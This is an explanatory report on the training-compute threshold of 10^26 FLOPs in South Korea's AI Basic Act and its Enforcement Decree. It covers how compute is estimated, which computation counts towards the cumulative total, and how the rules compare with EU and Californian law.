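# Training-compute criteria in South Korea's AI Basic Act and in laws and proposals outside the EU and the US

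## Training compute and South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, promotes the country's AI industry and sets safety and transparency duties for companies that develop AI or build products on it. If the computation used to train an AI reaches 10^26 floating-point operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) and the AI meets two further conditions, the company responsible must manage the AI's risks over its whole life and report the results to the government. The EU has a similar threshold at 10^25 and California has one at 10^26. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT), which administers the Act, cites both as reference points for the Korean figure in its November 2025 press release, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*.

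### What a FLOP is and why laws count them

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as one addition or one multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. An AI model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. Training exposes the model to data and adjusts the parameters a little at a time, and every adjustment takes arithmetic. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations the whole process requires. The Korean test uses a cumulative total, the sum over all the stages of training that the law counts.

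Regulators took an interest in training compute largely because a developer can estimate it from its plans before training starts and calculate it before releasing the model. Capabilities can't be tested until there is a model, and the number of users is unknown until after release. Heim and Koessler add that training compute is easy to calculate, that a cloud provider can check it without seeing the developer's secrets, and that it rises with the cost of training, so a high threshold leaves small companies unaffected.

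The evidence that training compute affects what models can do comes from scaling laws, the regularities that researchers have found between the compute used to train a model and its error in predicting the next piece of text. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reproduces a chart of 231 language models in which larger training runs have lower error. Lower error tends to go with broader ability, and more able models are both easier to misuse and more widely relied upon. Erben and colleagues note that compute correlates only weakly with performance averaged over many tasks, though enough to allow predictions of benchmark results, and that it does not reliably predict performance on any single task. Heim and Koessler would therefore use a threshold only as a first filter to pick out models for closer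 examination, and would base the choice of safety measures on the findings of that examination.

Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, so a fixed threshold that only the largest training run exceeds one year may cover many runs a few years later.

### Two ways to estimate the total

Developers usually estimate the total number of operations used in training, either from the model's design and the amount of data or from the chips used and how long they ran.

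The parameter-based method starts from what happens to one token, a word or a fragment of a word, as the model trains on it. In the forward pass the model computes a prediction. This takes about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. In the backward pass the training software works out how each parameter should change, which costs about twice as much again, or four operations per parameter. That makes six operations per parameter per token, and hence the rule of thumb

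C = 6ND

where C is training compute in FLOPs, N the number of parameters active for each token and D the number of training tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Erben and colleagues put its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs by this formula, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens. That is a little under two fifths of the Korean threshold. A model of the same size would reach 10^26 after about 41 trillion tokens.

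The formula counts only active parameters, which matters for a common design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some parts of the model. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion for each token counts as 50 billion, so it needs far more data to reach a given total than its full size suggests. The formula also omits some computation that grows with the length of the texts. For Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens, a detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25 operations, only about 6% more than the formula. A model trained mainly on texts of 100,000 tokens or longer would need the detailed calculation.

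The hardware-based method ignores the model and looks at the machines:

C = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip could perform each second under ideal conditions. Erben and colleagues take the NVIDIA H100 as typical of the chips used in the leading training runs of the time. Its peak speed is close to 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit number format that was then standard. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a real run achieves. It is usually between 20% and 60%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for the result of an earlier step.

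Suppose a developer runs 30,000 such chips at 40% utilisation for 100 days. A day has 86,400 seconds, so 100 days come to 8.64 million, and

30,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^26 FLOPs

which is just over the Korean threshold. Nothing in the example is exotic. Leading runs last two to four months, according to Erben and colleagues, and xAI's site in Memphis became the first to reach 100,000 H100s in July 2024. At the same utilisation, a cluster of that size would pass 10^26 in about 29 days.

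The accuracy of the result depends on the utilisation figure. At 20%, the same 30,000 chips would reach about 5.2 × 10^25 in 100 days, well below the threshold, and at 60% they would reach 1.6 × 10^26. The number format matters too, since a chip's peak speed is typically twice as high in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one, and a calculation that uses the wrong peak from the data sheet will be off by that factor.

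The two methods give similar estimates when the inputs are known. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average; earlier work that had to guess some of the inputs found a factor of at most two. A difference of this size doesn't matter for most models, because they are far from any threshold, but it can determine whether a model near a threshold exceeds it. A model at 8 × 10^25 by one method could easily be at 1.1 × 10^26 by the other. Erben and colleagues propose that developers in the EU report both figures and that the regulator take their geometric mean (the square root of the product), which here would be about 9.4 × 10^25 and leave the model below 10^26.

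The hardware-based method counts everything that ran on the developer's own chips, whatever the training technique, but it cannot easily separate different kinds of work on the same chip, and it misses work done on someone else's machines. The parameter-based method can assign operations to each stage of training, but it requires details about the model and its data that developers tend to guard. A law that counts only some activities is therefore easier to apply with the parameter-based method, but there is reason to prefer the hardware-based method if outsiders are to check the total.

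### Why the threshold is not "per second"

The hardware formula contains two quantities that English accounts of the Korean law sometimes confuse: FLOPs, the number of floating-point operations performed, and FLOP/s, the number performed per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of an NVIDIA A100, an older chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOPs in a week at full speed. At that rate, it would take about 10,000 years to reach 10^26 FLOPs.

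*South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026), an otherwise useful overview for the Stimson Center, mistakenly describes high-performance AI as a system capable of 10^26 floating-point operations per second, and a footnote defines "FLOPs" as a measure of computing speed. The mistake is easy to make because "FLOPs", a plural that refers to a number of operations, looks almost the same as "FLOPS", a common abbreviation for operations per second. An unofficial English translation of MSIT's press release includes "per second" in its main text but not in its annex, which summarises the draft decree article by article and gives the figure as 10^26 floating-point operations or more.

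The annex is right to treat the criterion as a total amount of computation rather than a rate. Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026), a Korean law firm's briefing on the Act and decree as they came into force, gives it as a cumulative 10^26 or more floating-point operations used in training, with no unit of time. "Cumulative" would make little sense for a rate, since speeds can't be added up over months of training.

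The number of chips required also shows that the Korean threshold is a total amount of computation, not a speed. At 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, a speed of 10^26 FLOP/s would take 10^11 (a hundred billion) H100s running at their theoretical peak, a million times the number xAI had assembled in Memphis. Such a machine would complete a threshold-sized training run every second. A threshold set at that speed would cover nobody now or in the foreseeable future, whereas any company that can run a few tens of thousands of chips for a few months can reach the actual threshold.

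### The Act and the AI it regulates

The National Assembly passed the Act on 26 December 2024. The government promulgated it as Act No. 20676 on 21 January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, an online guide by the law firm DLA Piper, gives these dates. The Act's full title is usually translated as either the "Basic Act" or the "Framework Act" on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and the Establishment of Trust. The Korean word *gibonbeop* literally means "basic act", but official translation guidelines prefer "framework act", according to a note in *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

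Much of the AI Basic Act supports industry rather than restricting it. Articles 13 to 26 cover research support, training data, start-ups, data centres and other assistance, according to the English table of contents published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026). Articles 31 to 35 contain the duties that concern particular kinds of AI. These duties apply to "AI business operators", a term that covers both those who develop AI and those who offer products or services using it, and they concern three categories of AI.

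Generative AI produces text, sound, images and other content by imitating the structure of the data it takes in. Companies that offer it must tell users in advance that they will be using AI, and must label what it produces.

Under the Act, a system is high-impact AI if it operates in a listed field and may significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights. The fields include energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear facilities, hiring, loan assessment and the grading of school pupils. Training compute is not a criterion, so a small program that ranks job applicants can be high-impact AI even if its training took a few minutes on one computer.

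AI covered by the safety duty in Article 32 is usually called "high-performance AI". The duty applies to AI that meets the 10^26 threshold as well as conditions about the technology and the risk. Shin & Kim also uses the term "large-scale AI" for the same AI, and the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, uses "large-scale advanced AI systems".

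One product can belong to several categories. In an example from Shin & Kim, a company that develops its own generative AI and uses it to screen loan applications is a provider of both generative and high-impact AI. If training had also used at least 10^26 FLOPs and the other conditions were met, the safety duty would apply too.

### Four layers of text

The Act itself does not contain the 10^26 figure. Korean legislation commonly leaves such details to lower-ranking rules. The rules on the safety duty have four layers, three of them binding in principle.

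The Act creates the duty, and its Enforcement Decree, a binding presidential decree, sets the compute threshold in Article 24 (Article 23 in the draft of November 2025). The decree took effect on the same day as the Act. The government amended the decree on 20 July 2026 to match unrelated changes to the Act, and a comment on the duty from August 2026 still gives 10^26 as the current threshold.

That comment is *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026), by BSA, a software industry association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI. It responds to MSIT's draft of the third layer, the notice (*gosi* in Korean), which is a ministerial rule on how companies are to carry out the duty. Article 32(3) of the Act leaves that subject to the notice, so the notice will bind companies once MSIT issues it. The notice was still a draft on 24 August 2026, the date of the comment, in which BSA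 asked the ministry to postpone it until a wider review of the Act had finished.

Guidelines are the lowest layer and are not binding. In them, MSIT explains how it interprets the rules and recommends ways to comply. MSIT released the guideline on the safety duty on the day the Act took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT released artificial intelligence safety assurance guidelines*. BSA complains that the draft notice does not explain how it will work with this guideline.

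As of late August 2026, the decree set a binding training-compute threshold of 10^26, and companies had non-binding advice on how to apply it to their models. The detailed rules for calculating training compute were in the draft notice, which MSIT could still change.

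## Which AI the South Korean safety duty covers

Article 32(1) of the AI Basic Act requires operators to take safety measures for AI systems whose cumulative training compute exceeds a level set by presidential decree, according to Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance*, a legal publisher's guide to the Act. Training compute is the only condition in the article itself, and the two others come from rules made under the Act. Article 32 has kept its number through the amendments so far, according to the Korea Legislation Research Institute's table of contents for the version of 20 January 2026.

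According to BSA's August 2026 comment, the decree sets three conditions. The AI must have been trained with at least 10^26 FLOPs in total, it must be built and operated with state-of-the-art AI technology, and it must pose a risk of broad and serious effects on human life, physical safety and fundamental rights.

The safety duty covers an AI only if it meets all three conditions. BSA and Eichen both say so explicitly, Eichen in *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, an article on the final decree and the guidelines. An AI that has passed the compute threshold is therefore exempt if it fails the technology or risk condition, but meeting those two conditions does not make the duty apply to an AI that has not passed the threshold.

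Some accounts suggest that the duty covers more AI than it does, by implying that a system need not meet all three conditions. Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*, on the September 2025 draft, seems to treat advanced systems with a certain amount of training data and systems that could seriously affect people as two separate groups. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, a law firm's summary of the same drafts, says at one point that the duty applies to systems above 10^26 FLOPs "or otherwise designated as frontier/high-risk". BSA lists the three conditions but, a few paragraphs later, writes as if passing 10^26 were enough.

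### From the September draft to the final decree

MSIT presented a first draft of the decree to the National AI Strategy Committee on 8 September 2025 and published drafts of two notices and five guidelines on 17 September. The drafts already included all three conditions. Bae, Kim & Lee's *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines* (2025) summarises the draft notice as applying the duty to systems that reach 10^26 FLOPs, incorporate state-of-the-art technology and can have broad and material effects on life, safety and fundamental rights.

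From 12 November to 22 December, the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) consulted on a revised draft of the decree. Article 23 of that draft set the compute threshold at 10^26. According to the annex to MSIT's press release, the article also allowed further criteria, based on technological progress and the level of risk, to apply to AI above the threshold. The wording of those criteria was still in the draft notice. In its comments on the last day of the consultation, BSA quoted the technology and risk conditions from Article 3(2) of the notice and only the compute threshold from the decree.

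BSA asked MSIT to suspend the Act's regulatory provisions and to abandon compute as a criterion, but MSIT did neither. Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* that, two days after the consultation closed, the ministry said it would finalise the decree without major amendments and refused to suspend the obligations. The President signed the final text, Presidential Decree No. 36053, on 21 January 2026, a day before it took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* (2026).

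The technology and risk conditions seem to have moved from the notice to the decree along the way. In August 2026 BSA attributed all three conditions to the decree, and Article 3(2) of the draft notice, where two of them had been, now dealt with counting compute. The move hardly changes the test, but it does change its legal status. The decree has been binding since January 2026, whereas conditions found only in the notice would still have been proposals in August. (Whether a decree may add conditions to a statute that mentions only compute is a separate question about delegation.)

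The July 2026 revision of the decree seems to have left the conditions unchanged, since the changes listed in MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) concern public procurement, support for start-ups and help for groups vulnerable to AI.

### Why MSIT chose 10^26

The Ministry of Science and ICT briefly explains the figure in the main text of its November press release, referring to regulatory trends abroad, "such as the U.S. 10 to the 26th power standard", and to advances in AI technology.

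MSIT also knew of the EU's lower threshold but took the higher American one. This fits the rest of the release, where the ministry describes its approach as promotion rather than regulation, with only the minimum necessary requirements. The threshold reflects a choice about which foreign law to match and how few companies to burden. The ministry does not argue that AI becomes dangerous at 10^26 FLOPs, or that a model at 3 × 10^25 is safe. In September 2025, according to Asia Business Daily, no model in Korea or abroad met the standard, though the government expected some to appear.

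The two other conditions make more sense as preparation for future models. If the threshold already excluded every existing model, MSIT had little need for more filters to protect small developers. But as training gets cheaper, more models will pass 10^26, and some of them will be neither advanced nor dangerous.

### Judging the technology and the risk

A developer can calculate training compute, but deciding whether a technology is state of the art, or whether a risk is broad and serious, takes judgement. The Korean rules give much less guidance on these two questions than on compute.

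The draft notice that BSA quoted in December 2025 included the condition that the system use the most advanced of the AI technologies currently in use. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOPs in 2026 and still sells it in 2029. Its training compute will be the same, but its technology may well no longer be the most advanced. Read literally, the condition would then release the developer from the duty, even though the chatbot would be as capable as before and might have more users. MSIT could avoid this result by judging the technology once, when training ends or when the product goes on sale.

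It is also unclear what the developer should compare. If "technology" means technique, a developer could train a very large model by well-known methods and argue that none of its technology is state of the art. If it means performance, the developer needs to know which tests count and how close to the best a model must come. If training on this scale is itself a sign of state-of-the-art technology, the condition adds almost nothing to the threshold.

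For the risk condition, Article 2(1) of the draft notice, as BSA quotes it in August 2026, defines risk as the possibility of harm to life, physical safety or fundamental rights over the AI's life cycle, together with the severity of that harm. The September 2025 draft was limited to technically foreseeable cases, according to Bae, Kim & Lee, but the definition BSA quotes has no such limit.

BSA considers the definition too vague. The definition does not specify whether harm to a person's body has to be physical injury, or how bad the injury must be. The fundamental rights in Articles 10 to 37 of the Korean constitution include equality, choice of occupation, privacy, free expression and property, so many software errors could infringe one of them. BSA is writing about which incidents companies must report, but the same difficulty arises in deciding which AI the duty covers. The words "broad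 and serious" exclude some errors. A chatbot that gives one customer a wrong answer about a refund may affect that person's property, but the effect is neither broad nor serious. The words do not specify how many people must be affected, or how much harm each must suffer.

According to Digital Policy Alert, the guideline on the safety duty covers how to determine whether the duty applies. Its September 2025 draft concentrated on compute. Bae, Kim & Lee list the topics under its scope: which systems the threshold covers, when to assess total training compute, what to include in it and how to calculate it. None of these would help a developer that knows its total determine whether its AI is risky enough for the duty to apply.

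In practice the developer first judges whether its AI meets the criteria, and Eichen reports that the deadline for submitting documents to MSIT runs from that determination. In December 2025 BSA asked for a simple procedure in which a company could submit test results and technical documents to show that its model posed no risk of widespread and serious harm. BSA's argument for this was partly mistaken. BSA objected that a compute threshold automatically treats every compute-heavy model as "high-impact", which confuses two of the Act's categories and overlooks the further conditions that BSA had just quoted. The request is still sensible, because the risk condition depends on judgement and is of limited use to a company that can't find out in advance how MSIT will judge.

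### A model or a system built on it

Training produces a model. A system combines one or more models with other components, such as a user interface, content filters or a connection to a company's records, and puts them to some use. One large language model can be the basis of hundreds of systems, including translation tools, chatbots and programs that write code.

Article 32(1) refers to AI systems. The Act defines an AI system, in CSET's translation, as one that infers results such as predictions, recommendations and decisions for a given objective, with varying autonomy and adaptability. But the threshold is based on training compute, and developers train models. Commentators use the two terms interchangeably. Eichen, for example, writes that the requirements apply to an "AI model" and then describes the compute used to train "the system". According to BSA, neither the Act nor the draft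 notice makes clear whether the duty applies to models or systems.

BSA wants MSIT to apply the duty to the model. It argues that a law concerned with training compute is about the underlying technology, the model, and not how other companies use it. It also argues that each company should answer only for risks it knows about and can control, and a company that builds a translation tool on someone else's model had no part in the training.

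Whether the duty attaches to models or systems would affect how many assessments are needed and which products are covered. Suppose one developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOPs and 200 companies build products on it. If the duty attaches to the model, one assessment has to consider everything the model might be used for. If it attaches to systems, each of the 200 products needs a separate assessment, and the results could differ, since a medical adviser might meet the risk condition when a menu translator does not. Now suppose a product combines two models that each took 6 × 10^25 FLOPs to train. Neither model reaches the threshold, and the product would reach it only if a system's total includes the training compute of every model inside it.

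BSA's argument is strong on the compute condition and weaker on the other two. The technology condition refers to how the AI is built and operated, and operation applies to systems. The risk of harm depends on filters, monitoring and the tools a model can use, as well as on the model itself. The guideline also seems to be written for systems. Eichen's list of changes that can make a downstream company responsible for the safety duty includes a new deployment environment that expands the AI's use, which may involve no training. BSA's members also have an interest in the answer, because many of them, such as Salesforce and Workday, sell business software, and attaching the duty to models would spare a company that only built a product on another developer's model.

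One workable answer would be to apply the compute condition to the model and judge the risk by how people can be expected to use it. MSIT has not settled the question. In March 2026 it set up a study group on reforming the Act, with members from universities, industry associations and civil society. BSA, which takes part, expects the group to consider this question and whether cumulative compute is still a suitable criterion.

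### Three hypothetical cases

The duty would almost certainly apply to a general-purpose chatbot that was trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOPs, is among the best available and has millions of users in Korea. It meets the compute condition, and on any reasonable reading its technology is state of the art. It very likely meets the risk condition too, because so many people use it for so many purposes, including medical and legal questions, and some of them may try to misuse it. The developer's best chance of escaping the duty would come years later, if the technology were no longer state of the art.

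A weather model with the same training compute is much harder to classify. The December wording of the technology condition compares AI technologies in general, not those used for one purpose, and a model might produce the world's best forecasts with a design that is ordinary by the standards of other fields. The risk condition is just as difficult to apply. Nobody can ask a weather model for help with a crime, but if a national weather service relied on it to decide when to evacuate a coast, a missed typhoon could kill many people, which is certainly a broad and serious effect on life. The developer might reply that the model reduces the danger because older forecasts missed more typhoons, but that matters only if the condition concerns added risk. The draft guideline on high-impact AI does compare risk with the existing baseline, according to Bae, Kim & Lee, but it governs a different category.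 A developer and MSIT could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the duty applies.

The third case is a chatbot that outperforms the first one, thanks to better data and methods, after only 6 × 10^25 FLOPs of training. That is 60% of the threshold, so the duty clearly does not apply, however advanced or risky the chatbot is. It could come under the duty later if it were trained with another 4 × 10^25 FLOPs and that training counted towards the total. Until then, its provider has the Act's transparency duties for generative AI, and may have others if the chatbot is used for a sensitive purpose.

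The compute condition thus clearly excludes the more capable chatbot, which is the hardest result to defend. A risk condition is useful for cases like the weather model, but this one is too vague to determine whether the duty covers that model.

### The contrast with high-impact AI

Operators do not consider training compute when they identify high-impact AI, the Act's category for sensitive uses. Eichen writes that the guidelines require an operator to check the field of use and then the likely effect on people, both before putting the AI into service.

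An AI system is generally not high-impact if someone with proper authority really reviews its output and makes the final decision, Eichen explains, but a reviewer who merely approves whatever the AI recommends does not exempt it. In some fields human review is irrelevant. Whether a medical device is high-impact, for example, depends on its classification under the Digital Medical Products Act. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that when the AI Basic Act took effect, the government said no domestic service was high-impact, though it thought highly automated cars might be in future.

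The same article says that Korea uses technical thresholds while the EU regulates AI by its application. This contrast is misleading because the EU also has a compute threshold, and Korea also regulates by application through its list of high-impact fields.

Under Article 33, an operator that is unsure whether its AI is high-impact can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) to confirm. MSIT's November draft allowed 30 days for this, with one 30-day extension. The answer does not bind the courts, according to Eichen, but it tells the operator the ministry's view. BSA wanted a similar process for the safety duty.

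Lee points out that an AI system in both categories faces two sets of requirements. Suppose a company trains a leading chatbot with 2 × 10^26 FLOPs and sells a version that ranks job applicants. The chatbot's training compute, technology and general risks bring it under Article 32. The hiring version also comes under Article 34 if employers rely heavily on its rankings, because hiring is on the list. The company would then have to manage risks under both articles. For the hiring version, it would also have to prepare explanations of the results, protect users, provide for human supervision and keep records.

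If the company instead requires a qualified recruiter to review every application and make the decision, the hiring product may no longer be high-impact. The safety duty would still apply to the chatbot, because the recruiter's review does not change the chatbot's training compute and removes only one of the many risks of a general-purpose chatbot.

BSA wants MSIT to separate the categories more sharply, applying the safety duty to models and the high-impact duties to systems. In the hiring example, one company would still have both sets of duties. If a second company had built the hiring product, the chatbot's developer would be responsible for the model and the second company for how employers use the product.

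## What counts towards South Korea's 10^26 total

The Enforcement Decree sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOPs of cumulative training compute, but developers also do a lot of computation outside the main training run, such as cleaning data, testing designs, starting runs that go wrong and are abandoned, and training a model further after release. Article 3(2) of MSIT's draft notice contains a proposed rule on what to count. BSA quotes the rule in its comment of 24 August 2026, when the notice was not yet in force.

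Under the draft, cumulative compute includes "all training-related computation, including data preprocessing and fine-tuning". A developer may exclude only computation that did not materially contribute to an actual improvement in the AI's performance.

"Training-related" computation evidently includes work outside a training run, because it covers preprocessing, which doesn't change the model's parameters. Preprocessing includes jobs such as removing duplicate pages, filtering out poor ones and splitting text into tokens. Simple preprocessing takes too few operations to matter, but some developers use a language model to grade every page. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 20-billion-parameter grader that processes 100 trillion tokens uses 4 × 10^24 FLOPs, or 4% of the threshold.

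The exclusion is optional, so a developer can count everything to avoid disputes. It is unclear from the quoted words who decides whether computation contributed, though in practice the developer will judge first. BSA's quotation omits some words just before "may be excluded", and the omitted words could contain a condition, such as a duty to keep evidence.

### A model close to the threshold

Consider a hypothetical Model M, with 4 × 10^11 active parameters and 3.75 × 10^13 training tokens. By the formula C = 6ND, its first training run takes

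6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3.75 × 10^13) = 9.0 × 10^25 FLOPs

Post-training adds 0.8 × 10^25. The developer also used 0.5 × 10^25 for generating synthetic data, which is training text written by an AI, and 1.5 × 10^25 for runs it abandoned.

| What the developer counts | Total (× 10^25 FLOPs) | Reaches 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| First run | 9.0 | No |
| First run and post-training | 9.8 | No |
| First run, post-training and synthetic data | 10.3 | Yes |
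| First run, post-training and abandoned runs | 11.3 | Yes |
| Everything | 11.8 | Yes |

The first run and post-training clearly count, since the draft covers all training-related computation and expressly includes fine-tuning. Together they leave Model M 2% short of the threshold, so whether it meets the compute condition depends on how much of the compute for synthetic data and abandoned runs also counts. Including either in full is enough.

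Few developers will face this problem. If all the compute used for a model adds up to less than 10^26, the model is below the threshold however the rule is read. If the compute that certainly counts reaches 10^26 by itself, the model meets the threshold even if the exclusion covers the rest. The rule needs a closer reading only when the full total reaches 10^26 but the compute that certainly counts does not, as with Model M.

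### When and how to calculate the total

The quoted wording of Article 3(2) gives neither a date nor a method for the calculation. Both are left to MSIT's non-binding guideline of January 2026. The published summaries that cover counting describe the guideline's September 2025 draft, and Bae, Kim & Lee mention its rules on timing and components without stating them.

Baker Botts identifies three methods in that draft: theoretical estimation, empirical or statistical estimation, and hardware logs. Theoretical estimation presumably corresponds to the parameter-based method, and hardware logs to the hardware-based method. Baker Botts does not explain the empirical method, but it may involve measuring a sample and extrapolating. If Model M's first run had 2.5 million training steps and a representative sample averaged 3.6 × 10^19 FLOPs per step, the estimate would again be 9.0 × 10^25. The sample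 would have to include any later steps that used longer texts, because those take more computation.

Calculating compute from hardware logs can easily give a different result. If Model M's first run achieved 40% utilisation but the developer assumed 45%, the developer would calculate 1.01 × 10^26 and conclude that the first run alone had reached the threshold.

The two methods can also give different totals when every input is correct. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results from the forward pass and recomputes them during the backward pass. If it repeats the entire forward pass, each token takes about eight operations per parameter instead of six. Model M's first run then involves 1.2 × 10^26 operations, though the formula still gives 9.0 × 10^25. The extra operations are training-related, but they only reproduce numbers already computed, and a developer with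 more memory could have trained an identical model without them. The developer would therefore have a good argument for leaving them out under the draft notice. If MSIT accepted either method without requiring an adjustment for recomputation, the developer of Model M could put the model above or below the threshold by choosing the method.

The total grows over time, so it matters when it is assessed. Model M's total is 9.0 × 10^25 when its first run ends and 9.8 × 10^25 after post-training, and later updates will add more. An early assessment gives the developer and MSIT time to prepare, but one at release is more accurate. Heim and Koessler favour compute as a criterion partly because a developer can estimate it before training starts. The exclusion makes this harder because nobody can know at that point which runs will contribute to the finished model. A developer can still plan with the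 full total as an upper limit and deduct the excluded runs later.

The notice and the guideline both cover the components of the total. If they differ, the notice will prevail once it is in force, because the guideline is only advice. A company that calculated its total from the January guideline might then have to recalculate it. BSA makes a similar complaint about the whole draft notice, arguing that companies would build procedures around requirements that MSIT may soon replace, then have to rebuild them.

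### Hard cases

The wording of Article 3(2) that BSA quotes settles some difficult cases, leaves others arguable and does not address the rest. The guideline may resolve some of the open cases, and MSIT can still change the draft.

That continued training after release counts is settled. Fine-tuning is in the text, the threshold is cumulative, and there is no exception for models already on the market. Suppose the developer of Model M counts 9.8 × 10^25 FLOPs at release and then updates the model every three months, using 0.1 × 10^25 each time. The second update brings the total to exactly 10^26, so the model reaches the threshold after half a year on sale. The developer might object that each update is only about 1% of the total and therefore contributes nothing material. But if that argument worked, a developer could avoid the threshold indefinitely by training in small enough instalments.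 It makes more sense to judge the updates together. (When another company does the fine-tuning, there is the further question of who becomes responsible.)

It is debatable whether the compute used to generate synthetic data counts towards the total. The case against counting it is that generating text is an ordinary use of a finished model, and that a developer that collects text written by people doesn't count the work of writing it. But the draft counts preprocessing, and synthetic data is often made by having a model rewrite existing web pages in a cleaner form, which is hard to distinguish from preprocessing.

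Another reason to count the computation used to generate synthetic training data is that post-training with reinforcement learning also relies on text the model generates. The model writes answers, software scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter and learning from it takes about six, so writing accounts for about a quarter of the computation if the developer uses every answer, and more than half if the developer discards three quarters of them. This writing is clearly training-related, so it would be odd to count the computation it uses but exclude the computation used to generate text a month earlier for the same purpose.

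The developer of Model M would therefore probably have to count its synthetic data, which brings the total to 1.03 × 10^26. It could still try to deduct the computation used to generate text that it then discarded. The 0.5 × 10^25 FLOPs is enough to generate about 6 trillion tokens with a model of the same size, and a quality filter might reject many of them. If the filter rejected more than 60% and the deduction were allowed, Model M would fall back below the threshold. However, rejecting the bad text makes the remainder useful, so the rejects arguably did contribute.

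The quoted wording also does not address whose computation counts when a developer trains on data from elsewhere. A developer that buys synthetic text may not know how much computation the seller used. If 50 developers train on the same public collection and the computation used to produce it is counted in full for each of them, the same computation is counted 50 times.

Whether failed and abandoned runs count is also arguable, but the exclusion is most useful here. If a hardware fault destroys the last six hours of work and the developer repeats them, the lost hours had no effect on the final model. The same is true if a run becomes unstable and the developer returns to an earlier saved copy. Experiments are less clear. A developer may train several small models to choose a design, or abandon a large run after learning that its data mix was poor. None of those parameters survive, but the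 released model is better for what the developer learned. Whether such experiments count depends on whether knowledge is a material contribution. For Model M, the answer would probably determine whether the total reaches 10^26 FLOPs even without the synthetic data, because only 0.2 × 10^25 of the 1.5 × 10^25 FLOPs spent on abandoned runs would have to count.

Abandoned runs arguably fall outside the rule even without the exclusion, because the threshold concerns the training of a particular AI and a discarded model was a different one. However, the phrase "all training-related computation" suggests a wider scope.

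In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher", and often becomes much better than if it had trained on ordinary text alone. Suppose Model M is the teacher, and the student has 5 × 10^10 parameters and trains on 10^13 tokens. The student's own training takes 3 × 10^24 FLOPs. If Model M processes all the same tokens to produce the outputs, that takes another 8 × 10^24, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25. Whether the compute used to produce the outputs counts is arguable for the same reasons as with synthetic data, but this student is far below the threshold either way.

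The quoted wording does not specify whether the teacher's own training counts towards the student's total. If it counted, the student's total would include at least 9.8 × 10^25 FLOPs from Model M and reach about 1.09 × 10^26. If Model M's synthetic data did not count, the student would then be above the threshold and its more capable teacher below it, which is a strong reason to leave the teacher's training out. But if it is left out, a student of a teacher far above the threshold could be highly capable and still count as a small model. The exclusion doesn't help with this choice, since the teacher's training plainly improved the student.

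South Korea's rules do not address merged models. Developers sometimes fine-tune several copies of one model for different skills and then average their parameters. The averaging itself takes a trivial amount of computation. If the developer of Model M made one copy for programming and another for conversation, each would add 0.8 × 10^25 FLOPs of post-training to a first run of 9.0 × 10^25. Counting the first run and both rounds of post-training gives 1.06 × 10^26. This total fits the words "all training-related computation" best, since it includes every operation once. Counting only one copy gives 9.8 × 10^25, and adding the two copies' totals gives 1.96 × 10^26 because it includes the first run twice. The developer could still argue that one of the copies added nothing material to the merged model.

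Finally, training in a lower-precision format does not lower the total, on a plain reading of the threshold. Developers increasingly train in 8-bit formats instead of 16-bit ones, but an 8-bit floating-point multiplication is still one floating-point operation. The threshold is a number of operations, and the quoted wording does not give less weight to those with lower precision.

South Korea's rules do not address integer arithmetic, which uses whole numbers. Read literally, a total in FLOPs excludes integer operations because they are not floating-point operations. But Article 3(2) of the draft refers to all training-related "computation", which does not distinguish between types of number. Developers seldom train large models wholly with integers, but they often use integers to run finished models, including to generate synthetic data. If Model M's synthetic data came from a model running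 on integers, the total under a literal count would stay at 9.8 × 10^25. An estimate from parameters and tokens would still add 0.5 × 10^25, because that method ignores the number format. MSIT could resolve the difference by counting integer operations that replace floating-point ones.

### The missing definition of a material contribution

BSA objects that MSIT has not defined a "material contribution". It points out that companies routinely fine-tune models, train them further and adapt them to particular applications, and need to know which of these activities could bring them under the safety duty. It asks MSIT to define the term, not to delete the exclusion.

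The complaint is justified, because a developer has to know what performance means to apply the exclusion, and fine-tuning often improves one ability while weakening another. A version of Model M adapted for Korean legal documents may become better at law and worse at mathematics. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests may not raise any test score, and some scores may fall slightly. Read literally, the exclusion might let a developer leave that safety training out of the total, even though the same paragraph expressly includes fine-tuning. One advantage is that no developer would hold back on safety training to stay below the threshold, but MSIT probably did not intend this result.

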